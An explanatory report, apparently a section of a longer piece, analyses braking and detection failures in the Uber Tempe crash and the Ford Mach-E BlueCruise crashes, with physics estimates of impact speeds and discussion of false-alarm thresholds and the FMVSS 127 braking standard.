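After the crash, Uber changed both prediction rules. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them with the object's possible goals to predict its path. It could also assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

The NTSB asked Uber what difference its changes would have made in Tempe. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software then predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

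If Uber's account is accurate, this result shows that the sensors had collected enough information to identify Herzberg while there was still time to stop, so the failure lay in how the March software processed their readings.

The simulation provides much less evidence about the history rule. According to the NTSB, the September software contained the announced repairs "as well as other changes". It also labelled Herzberg correctly early on, and a steady pedestrian label might have been enough under the old rules. To test the history rule, Uber would have had to rerun the March software with the same wrong labels, changing only that rule. The NTSB documents contain no record of such a run.

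Replayed data is also limited because it was recorded from a car that did not brake for Herzberg. Once the simulated car slows down, its sensors would be in different places from the real ones, and the simulator has to estimate what they would have measured. This matters little for a detection 4.5 seconds before impact, but more for how the encounter ends.

Uber's engineers also knew which crash they had to prevent, and they had six months to work on the software. Success on that one recording does not show how the new version would handle a person pushing a pram or a shopping trolley. It also does not show how often the software would brake unnecessarily, because a program that braked for every unknown object would have passed too.

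The NTSB report describes Uber's simulation but doesn't mention any independent rerun. The docket document attributes the findings to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), with phrases such as "ATG reported" and "ATG stated". The final report, however, says in places that the results "showed" what the new software would have done. Both documents appear to rely on the same evidence.

### Tracking without a label

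Researchers have since developed several ways to follow objects whose labels are wrong or missing, but many trackers still use labels. *Easy-Poly* (Zhang and Lin, 2025), for example, uses a "class-aware" method to decide which new detection belongs to which existing track.

In *NOVA*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to track objects from categories that the detector had not learned from labelled examples. Labels for these objects tend to change from frame to frame, as Herzberg's did, so they argue that a tracker should prioritise continuity of movement. Their system uses a small language model to judge whether a new detection continues an existing track. During training, they replaced the names of unfamiliar categories with "Unknown", which pushed the model to rely on position and shape. On nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, average tracking accuracy for unfamiliar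 categories rose from 2.2% with the earlier method to 22.4%, which is still far too low for a car to depend on. Accuracy for familiar categories fell from 52.3% to 48.9%.

Another approach predicts motion without first dividing the scene into separate objects. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the car's surroundings into a grid seen from above and predicts how far the contents of each cell will move. A person pushing a bicycle would appear as a few occupied cells moving sideways, and the prediction would not depend on whether the system classified them as a vehicle or a bicycle.

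Giving up labels altogether would lose useful information about behaviour. In *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026) make a case for combining label-based and label-free prediction. Label-free predictions struggle with complex behaviour, while label-based ones fail on road users that the software recognises poorly. Their network predicts the movement of vehicles and, in parallel, of anything that occupies space. They warn that the input grids can misclassify slow or partly hidden objects as static, and train the network to correct this.

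Methods for measuring motion directly from lidar are improving quickly. *RVLoss* (2026) trains a network without human labels by finding the movement that best fits all the points on an object. On a 2026 benchmark, it cut the average error for moving objects, scaled by their speed, from 0.202 to 0.163. But pedestrians remain the hardest case. *Motion Cues from Image-based Point Tracking for LiDAR Scene Flow Estimation* (2026) lists errors by category for three earlier methods, and pedestrians have the highest error in all three. The most accurate method had an error of 0.27 for pedestrians and 0.17 for cars.

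## The one-second delay before braking in the Tempe crash

Uber's software detected that its car was about to hit Elaine Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. Engineers had hand-coded this delay, which Uber called action suppression. They had also programmed the software not to brake hard for a collision it could no longer avoid, and had limited how quickly braking could increase. Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because the other two choices would still have prevented hard braking.

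### The emergency rule

The NTSB describes the rule in enough detail to set it out as a procedure:

1. The software calculates how hard the car must brake to avoid a predicted collision. If 7 metres per second squared of deceleration and 5 metres per second cubed of jerk are enough, the car brakes normally.
2. If avoiding the collision would take more than either limit, the situation counts as an emergency. For one second the software withholds its planned braking while it checks the hazard and looks for another path. The operator can take over during that second but gets no alert.
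3. If nobody has taken over and the hazard is still there, the software works out whether braking within the same two limits would now avoid the collision.
4. If it would, the car brakes as hard as the limits allow.
5. If it would not, the car sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually. It does not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Step 3 used the same limits that defined the emergency in step 2. If they were too low to avoid the collision at the start of the second, they were usually still too low at the end, when a car travelling at 45 mph was 20 metres closer. The system could therefore brake hard only if something changed during that second, for instance if a car ahead sped up again or the software corrected its estimate of where an object was going. For an obstacle that stayed still, the rule always led to the alert and the gradual slowdown.

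Under this rule, recognising an obstacle a few metres later could greatly change what the car did. From 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits, so it would stop if the software recognised a stationary obstacle at 43 metres. If the software recognised the obstacle at 40 metres, braking at once within the same limits would have cut the impact speed to about 13 mph, but under the rule the car carried on until it was 20 metres away and then began to slow gradually.

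The check in step 3 only determines whether the car can avoid the collision. It treats an impact at 13 mph the same as one at 45 mph, so it gives no value to braking that merely reduces the speed. Uber's engineers almost certainly didn't think such braking was worthless, but their specification didn't account for impact speed.

The rule also withheld hard braking at an odd moment, when the hazard had lasted through a second of checking and was therefore less likely to be a false alarm. The NTSB does not explain this choice. The engineers may have thought that a collision that suddenly looked unavoidable was probably a perception error, since objects rarely appear in front of a car without warning.

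### The last 1.2 seconds

When the emergency began, the software started the one-second wait. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Its plan to steer around Herzberg no longer worked, and stopping within Uber's braking limits would have taken about 40 metres.

The operator, who had been looking down, did not take over. When the one-second delay ended, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg and travelling at 40.5 mph. The software checked again, found that it still could not avoid her within the limits, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

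The car slowed from 43.2 to 39 mph mostly because it was due to turn right at the next intersection, not because it was braking for Herzberg. It had planned to slow down for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact. Because of a short communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the emergency slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

### What immediate braking would have done

The figures below are estimates from the recorded speeds and do not come from the NTSB. They assume that braking starts from zero 1.2 seconds before impact, builds up as fast as the jerk limit allows, and never exceeds 7 metres per second squared.

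- Averaging the recorded speeds over the last 1.2 seconds gives a distance of about 22.3 metres. The starting speed of 43.2 mph is 19.3 metres per second.
- Under the 5 metres per second cubed limit, the deceleration after *t* seconds is 5*t*. By then the car has lost 2.5*t*² of its speed and travelled 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. It covers the 22.3 metres in about 1.23 seconds, loses 3.8 metres per second and hits Herzberg at 15.5 metres per second, or 35 mph.
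- After the crash Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. Under that limit the car reaches full deceleration in 0.35 seconds, after 6.6 metres, and is then travelling at 18.1 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over the remaining 15.7 metres leaves √(18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7), or about 10.4 metres per second. That is 23 mph.

The same method gives a rough idea of what each part of the rule contributed:

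| Change to the March 2018 software | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| None (recorded speed) | 39 mph |
| Remove the one-second delay only | 35 to 39 mph |
| Allow braking to reduce severity, but keep the delay | About 39 mph |
| Raise the jerk limit only | About 39 mph |
| Remove the delay and allow braking to reduce severity | 35 mph |
| Make all three changes | 23 mph |

Without the delay, the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. The NTSB does not give the rate of that slowdown, so the table shows a range. With the delay, only 0.2 seconds remained for braking, too little time for any setting of the other two rules to make much difference.

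The jerk limit accounts for most of the difference between 39 and 23 mph, because under the original limit the car had too little time left to reach full braking. Compared with an impact at 39 mph, one at 23 mph carries a little over a third of the energy, and one at 35 mph carries about four-fifths.

These estimates depend on the assumed starting deceleration. The car was already slowing at about 1.2 metres per second squared for its turn. If emergency braking had started from that level, the estimates would fall from 35 to about 30 mph and from 23 to about 22 mph, so the jerk limit would still matter, but less.

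Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, made a similar estimate soon after the preliminary report, which put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop …*, he calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in that time. To do so, its braking would have had to build up considerably faster than Uber's limit allowed.

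Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. If it had reached that deceleration instantly, it would have stopped in just under 21 metres, slightly short of Herzberg. But brakes take time to build up pressure. If deceleration could increase by no more than 20 metres per second cubed, up to a maximum of 0.92 g, the car would still have hit her at an estimated 15 to 16 mph.

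With all three changes in the table, the slower car would also have reached the point of impact about a quarter of a second later, and Herzberg would have walked roughly another 0.4 metres. That might have turned the collision into a glancing one. By the time the software recognised the emergency, better braking rules could reliably have made the impact less severe, but to be confident of avoiding it, the software would have needed to predict her path earlier.

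### False alarms and ride quality

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Its engineers had grounds for concern. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

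Business Insider reported in 2018 that Uber's software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles, and that cars stopped for them. The report was based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road.

The NTSB accepted part of Uber's reasoning, writing that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because a system under development will produce errors. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking only to lessen an impact, because the combination left fewer layers of protection if something went wrong. In its formal finding on braking, the NTSB criticised only that rule, which it concluded had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

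Waiting improves accuracy, but at 43 mph a car travels almost two metres every tenth of a second. *Fast or Accurate* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, uses Tempe as an example of a poorly managed trade-off between accurate and fast decisions. It attributes the problem to conflicting information from different sensors, but the NTSB's table shows labels that changed over time, almost all of them from the lidar. The trade-off the paper describes fits action suppression better, because the system waited a full second however quickly the evidence became clear.

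An emergency system can also delay braking until it confirms a hazard, rather than for a fixed time. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that filters out false alarms by checking for danger over consecutive sensor scans. In simulations of objects crossing the car's path, it braked in 1.12% of trials where no braking was needed. But it commanded braking in only about 76% of cases where a collision was avoidable (26,276 of 34,663). The design leaves crossings that stay visible for several scans mainly to the car's primary driving system, so it would still have depended on Uber's main software to respond in time to a pedestrian like Herzberg.

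Press reports suggest that passenger comfort gave Uber another reason to avoid hard braking. The company tracked what it called "bad experiences", in which a car braked too hard, jerked forcefully or otherwise startled its passengers. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes a weekly performance report from March 2017 in which cars averaged two miles between such events on one Arizona route. In BuzzFeed News' *My Not Too Fast, Not Too Furious Ride In A Self-Driving Uber*, a reporter described repeated hard braking that threw audio equipment off a seat.

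Business Insider reported that in November 2017 an Uber product manager set a target of one bad experience per ride for a demonstration at the end of the following year. Managers were also preparing to take Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride. Two days after the product manager set the target, several engineers said by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored more of its ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

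The engineers gave a safety reason in the email, although the timing is suggestive. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". This matches what Uber later told the NTSB. The link to ride quality comes from employees, one of whom pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Business Insider's main article says that the wish to impress Khosrowshahi "may have" contributed to the decision, while the Indian edition attributes to employees the claim that it did.

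Neither version explains the jerk limit. A low limit makes sense in ordinary driving because passengers feel jerk as a lurch. The NTSB does not say why Uber used the same limit in emergencies, and it does not mention the ride-quality target when it discusses the braking rule.

Another press account, published within two months of the crash, attributed it to software tuning meant to reduce false positives. According to Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona …*, the technology publication The Information reported from anonymous sources that the car had detected Herzberg but decided that "it didn't need to react right away". Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* added that Uber executives reportedly believed engineers had gone too far in making the software ignore harmless objects such as plastic bags.

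The final NTSB report describes no such setting, but it does describe two rules that could be loosely summarised that way. The software ignored "other" objects outside the car's path, and it delayed braking in emergencies to guard against false alarms. The Information's sources may have meant one of these rules, or a part of the software that the NTSB did not describe.

### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

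The test vehicle, a Volvo XC90, came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control.

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent braking commands at once. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. By December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death, the Volvo functions stayed on during automated driving.

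Early coverage tended to confuse the Volvo system with Uber's own braking rule. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the NTSB's preliminary report said that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", and that the system did not alert the operator. The final report explained more precisely that Uber's software could brake at up to 0.71 g but withheld that braking in emergencies, and sounded an alert only after the delay. Uber's system made all the detections in the record, and the inactive Volvo system logged nothing, but Streetsblog USA's *How Uber’s Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* credited Volvo's software with detecting her.

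Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulations, the car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

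The simulated Volvo system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, which gave it about four extra metres. It also braked immediately and was not subject to Uber's limits.

The simulation has weaknesses. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, although the crash happened at night. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the braking would have started. The system could also reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The impact speed would therefore have been at least 13 mph, but the simulation gave a figure of under 10 mph. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy.

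Physical tests provide some of the missing evidence. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the original crash and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The test took place in the dark, according to *Reality check* (2018), a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The institute's daytime-style track tests are less relevant because it ran them at 35 mph. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

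David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, said that the Volvo system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB wrote that it "might have", which better fits the evidence of a simulation with ideal sensors and a few track tests. But the NTSB also concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it replaced.

### Removing the delay

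Uber first shortened the action-suppression delay to less than a second, tested the effect, and then removed the delay. The new software also braked even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and it used the higher jerk limit. Uber made these changes before the NTSB (2019) sent its recommendation letters. The NTSB didn't ask for a change to the braking rule in any of the letters, but it did ask Arizona to require developers to plan for reducing the severity of crashes as well as preventing them.

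Uber told the NTSB that after it removed the delay, which was meant to guard against false alarms, it had seen no increase in hard braking for emergencies that were not real. This is encouraging, but Uber was then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, whereas the Tempe route was 11.2 miles long and driven at up to 45 mph.

Under the new jerk limit, and assuming the same maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph. So at the lower speed, the software can wait until an object is closer, and therefore easier to identify, before it has to brake hard.

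Uber also gave the NTSB no count of false alarms or miles driven, or at least the agency published none. If the old software had produced one false emergency every 1,000 miles, a car would have encountered one about every 1,000 laps of the Pittsburgh loop. According to the NTSB's docket report, Uber had removed the delay "coupled with other technical and operational changes". Better detection may have reduced false alarms while the new braking rule made each one more consequential.

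The Pittsburgh result is therefore evidence that Uber's later software could work without the delay at low speed, but it shows little about whether the March 2018 software could have done so at 45 mph, where removing the delay might have made the car brake hard for shadows. The NTSB's crash report contains no results from faster roads. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

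## Braking systems that ignore stationary vehicles at highway speed

To guard against false alarms, Uber's engineers made the car wait a second before braking, and Ford's engineers set a speed threshold. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control (ACC) in the Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected as moving. Both Mach-Es in the fatal crashes of early 2024 were travelling at more than 70 mph when they hit stationary cars, and neither braked.

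The data from Philadelphia are evidence against the obvious explanation that the rule caused the crashes. The San Antonio car failed to save the data that would settle the question.

### The cruise-control rule

Below a cut-off speed, adaptive cruise control (ACC) can brake for a stationary vehicle if the sensors establish that it is a hazard. The NTSB gives the cut-off as 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened the agency's engineering analysis, puts it at 62 mph (100 km/h). Neither agency explains the difference, but both cars were travelling well above 65 mph.

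"Stationary" here describes only a vehicle that the software has no record of moving. The rule therefore covers a car that broke down ten minutes before the Mach-E arrived, but not a car that brakes to a halt while the Mach-E is following it.

Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about its system mistaking signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles. Suddenly slowing for one of these, known as phantom braking, endangers the traffic behind. Part of the problem is that radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge all approach at the Mach-E's own speed, so radar cannot tell them apart by speed.

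At highway speed, the software has to pick out the right object from much further away because the car needs more room to stop. If ACC brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 67 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 187 metres from 75 mph. At longer range, a small error in direction can make a car on the hard shoulder appear to be in the Mach-E's lane. Ford's representatives said that long range brings "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection".

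Ford's engineers wrote this rule deliberately, and nothing suggests it malfunctioned. But drivers were unlikely to know about it. The owner's manual warns that ACC "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but does not mention that it ignores stationary vehicles above a certain speed.

The rule also applies on the highways where Ford offers hands-free driving, which works at up to 80 mph. The speed limit at the San Antonio crash site was 70 mph, so a driver at the limit would still have been going fast enough for ACC to ignore stopped cars.

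### The emergency brake's own test

The ACC rule does not apply to automatic emergency braking (AEB). According to the manual, AEB can detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the Mach-E's top speed. But AEB needs high confidence from the radar and camera combined, defined as a 5 on the software's scale of 0 to 5, while the collision warning has no such threshold.

Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current versions of these systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes, including high speed and darkness. The Mach-E therefore had two functions that could brake for a stopped car, but on a highway at night, Ford had blocked one and did not expect the other to work.

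Buyers could learn little about this from safety ratings. The Mach-E did well in the automatic emergency braking tests run by the US government, IIHS and Euro NCAP. But the two American programmes tested braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at no more than about 50 mph.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Hyundai Elantra stood in the left lane of Interstate 95, behind a Toyota Prius that had apparently broken down. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help. A third car, a Hyundai Genesis, swerved around them shortly before the Mach-E arrived. The Mach-E's BlueCruise module saved five readings a second for the last two seconds:

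| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle ahead, from radar and camera combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and 4.7 metres to the right |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and 5.1 metres to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the point of contact |

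The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. The software's confidence was 0 in every reading. The camera system detected no threat, and automatic emergency braking never requested braking. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the NTSB could not establish whether the driver received it.

The camera had captured the Elantra earlier than the table suggests. In a low-resolution image saved one second before impact, investigators could see a car about 30 metres ahead and what looked like a person beside it. The software had not detected the car in similar images.

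The stationary car was detected too late for the ACC rule to have mattered much. If ACC had started braking at 3 metres per second squared as soon as the car appeared in the data, it would have reduced the speed by 1.2 metres per second, or less than 3 mph, in the remaining 0.4 seconds. Lowering AEB's confidence requirement would not have helped much either. Braking at 1 g, with 0.2 seconds to build up, would have reduced the speed by about 6 or 7 mph. To stop from 72 mph, the car had to start braking that hard about 56 metres away, or 1.7 seconds away at that speed.

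Late detection remains the best explanation, but the log cannot confirm it. The module records only what it identifies as the lead vehicle in the Mach-E's lane, although the software tracks other objects too. The software may therefore have detected the Elantra earlier without identifying it as the vehicle ahead, and there is no record from before the last two seconds. The ACC rule did not keep stationary vehicles out of the log, however, since one was recorded with the Mach-E travelling at 71.7 mph.

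The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra until shortly before the crash, but the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes. Without the Genesis in the way, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 160 metres away, even with the curve and crest of the road. A car travelling at 71 mph covers that distance in about five seconds.

Speed made the crash worse. It happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. If the Mach-E had been travelling at 45 mph and its sensors had detected the Elantra at the same 15 metres, full emergency braking would have cut the impact speed to about 27 mph. The NTSB listed Ford's handling of speed as a contributing factor. Ford sells a version of ACC that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set that version to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

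### The missing record in San Antonio

The ACC rule is more likely to have mattered in the San Antonio crash, where the road was straight and lit and the stopped Honda was in the Mach-E's line of sight for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. The NTSB found that at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on.

The BlueCruise module reports vehicles up to 150 metres away. If the sensors had detected the Honda at that distance and ACC had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the Mach-E would have hit it at about 33 mph instead of 75. If the sensors detected the Honda only in the last half-second, or never, removing the rule would have made almost no difference.

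The module that should have recorded what the sensors detected in San Antonio saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power. Data from other modules show that AEB was switched on and never requested braking. The NTSB takes this to mean that "the system did not detect a forward hazard". But AEB also made no request in Philadelphia, where the radar and camera had registered a stationary vehicle with too little confidence to act. In San Antonio, the sensors may therefore have missed the Honda, detected it with low confidence, or detected it well enough for ACC to have braked if the rule had allowed it.

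NHTSA's engineering analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es, and the agency also looked at other Ford models with similar systems. It found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Besides the two fatal crashes, four were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. Many drivers who had not crashed complained that ACC failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, and that either they had to brake hard or AEB intervened.

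NHTSA wrote that problems detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions and in several near misses. The agency opened the analysis in January 2025 and does not appear to have closed it or obtained a recall. If the analysis is still open, it has missed the agency's 18-month target, which fell in July 2026.

### Accelerating towards a barrier

A car that detects nothing ahead may also speed up. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X running Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, steered out of its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It entered the area between the highway and an exit and hit the end barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver.

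According to the NTSB's 2020 report on the crash, the Tesla had been following another vehicle at well below the 75 mph its driver had set. Once there was no vehicle ahead, adaptive cruise control accelerated the car towards 75 mph. Tesla had not designed its collision-avoidance functions to detect the kind of barrier the car hit, and they neither warned the driver nor braked. According to the NTSB's Ford report, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

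The Philadelphia data show a weaker version of the same pattern. The Mach-E's speed drifted down to 70.7 mph, then rose to 72.3 mph over the last 1.2 seconds, after the Genesis had moved aside. The Mach-E had been travelling at 78 mph about a minute and a half before the crash, so ACC may have been returning to a higher set speed because the road appeared clear. The NTSB does not draw this conclusion and describes the speed as nearly constant. The crest in the road could also explain such a small change.

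In normal operation, drivers want ACC to speed up when the lane clears. But the software can only infer that a lane is clear from detecting nothing in it, and in Mountain View it failed to detect a barrier it had no means of recognising.

### When braking is worth it

Ford's engineers were trading off false alarms against missed hazards. Under the threshold formula given earlier, the car should brake when p, the probability of a real hazard, is above F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss.

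Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. In an invented example, cars pass 100,000 stationary objects that might be in their lane, and 10 of these are vehicles stopped in the lane. The sensor flags 99% of those vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. That produces about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

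Whether the car should brake on a 1% chance depends on the costs. Suppose that one in every 5,000 false alarms causes a crash as bad as hitting a stopped vehicle, and that nothing else about a false alarm matters. The cost of a miss then depends on how often the driver avoids a vehicle that the software has ignored:

| Stopped vehicles the driver avoids | M compared with F | Brake if p is above | Decision at p = 1% |
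|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 times | 0.02% | Brake |
| 9 in 10 | 500 times | 0.2% | Brake |
| 99 in 100 | 50 times | 2% | Do not brake |

The sensor and the road are the same in every row. With these numbers, the decision changes from ignoring the alarm to acting on it when a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers who assume a very attentive driver can justify ignoring the alarm, but doing so looks reckless if the driver is often looking at a screen or a phone. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers were distracted.

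A company could measure some of the inputs to a threshold, such as how often phantom braking leads to a rear-end crash. Others are value judgements, such as how many frightening false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one death, and whether a risk to strangers counts as much as a risk to the customer. The question about strangers is relevant to the Ford crashes, in which the three people who died were the drivers of the stationary cars and both Ford drivers had minor injuries. Setting a cut-off at 65 mph implies answers to these questions, even if nobody at Ford wrote them down.

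At higher speeds, the car has to decide from further away, so the evidence is weaker and p falls. But a car at 75 mph carries about 2.8 times as much energy as it does at 45 mph, so M rises and the threshold should fall too. Ford's rule accounts for the weaker evidence but not for the greater energy.

Above the cut-off speed, adaptive cruise control doesn't brake for a stationary vehicle, however strong the evidence is. This is stricter than any evidence threshold, because even a very high threshold would let the car brake when the evidence is overwhelming. The cut-off makes sense if another function handles the clear cases. Automatic emergency braking was supposed to, but Ford did not expect it to handle them at highway speed in the dark.

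A manufacturer could avoid much of this dilemma by not offering hands-free driving at speeds where the car cannot deal with a stopped vehicle. The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines on maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what the whole system can do. It asked Ford to keep AEB switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, limit speeding and improve its driver monitoring, but did not ask it to remove the ACC rule. CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise* reports that Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers.

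### Why false alarms can dominate tuning

Engineers see false alarms far more often than fatal failures to brake. Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles with software that brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles and causes one fatal crash every 100 million miles by failing to brake for a stopped car. The engineers will record about 1,000 false alarms and have a 99% chance of seeing no fatal crash. If they judge the software by these test results, every increase in the threshold for braking will look like an improvement.

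The public record does not show whether this happened at Ford. The company told the NTSB that its algorithms "balance the risk of false detections and subsequent unnecessary braking events", and that it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. The ratings at the time would not have corrected such a bias, because none of the three programmes tested braking for a stopped car at 70 mph.

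Engineers can get better evidence about misses without waiting for fatal crashes, by staging encounters with dummy cars on a track or counting the times a driver had to brake hard because ACC did not. Many of the non-crash reports in NHTSA's file describe such near misses. The reports come from a large fleet (Ford counted about 2.5 million of its vehicles with some form of partial automation), and drivers presumably don't report every case.

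### The evidence on phantom braking

Other evidence supports Ford's concern about false alarms. Other vehicles often hit Uber's test cars from behind, but the evidence from heavy trucks is more direct. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?* reports on a NHTSA investigation into certain Freightliner and Western Star trucks, whose drivers complained that AEB had activated with nothing in the road. Some said the brakes applied briefly and partially, slowing the truck only a little. In the worst cases the truck came "to a complete stop in the travel lane", becoming a stationary vehicle on a fast road, the same hazard that Ford's ACC ignores.

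The investigation was still under way when Overdrive wrote about it. Complaints like these show that phantom braking happens and can be severe, but not how often it happens per mile or how often it injures anyone. Truck braking systems may also behave differently from those in cars. NHTSA still lacks good figures for passenger cars and is trying to estimate F in the formula. In November 2026 it asked the public for data on false-positive braking and on the safety risks of unexpected braking (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*).

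### The federal braking standard

The request for data concerns Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It will require AEB on nearly all new cars and light trucks, and it replaces some of the manufacturers' discretion over thresholds with fixed requirements:

- Up to 62 mph, AEB must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead altogether, including a stationary one.
- From 62 to about 90 mph, AEB must activate, but the standard does not specify how much speed it has to shed.
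- AEB must also avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph.

The requirements for vehicles ahead also apply at night with low-beam headlights. The requirements cover only AEB, so a manufacturer could comply and still have an ACC rule like Ford's.

The NTSB concluded that the standard addresses the circumstances of both Ford crashes. But the cars were travelling at 72 and 75 mph, speeds at which braking briefly just before impact might be enough to comply. The NTSB acknowledges that the standard's benefit at those speeds is speculative. It calculated that a car able to stop from 62 mph must start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) away. If the same car braked at that distance from 74 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the lower impact speed would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. However, the standard does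 not require cars travelling above 62 mph to brake that early.

The standard also contains two tests for false alarms, both named in the Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover trenches in the road. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car passes between two parked vehicles. Neither test includes an overpass or a road sign, two of the objects Ford was worried about. A car could pass both tests and still brake for overpasses, but if it failed to stop for a test vehicle at 62 mph, the manufacturer would be in breach. The standard therefore gives manufacturers a reason to set lower thresholds than Ford chose, at least up to 62 mph.

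For most manufacturers, the compliance date is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In the headline of its press release, NHTSA describes the deadline as already extended, but the change is still a proposal, open for public comment for 60 days after it is published in the Federal Register.

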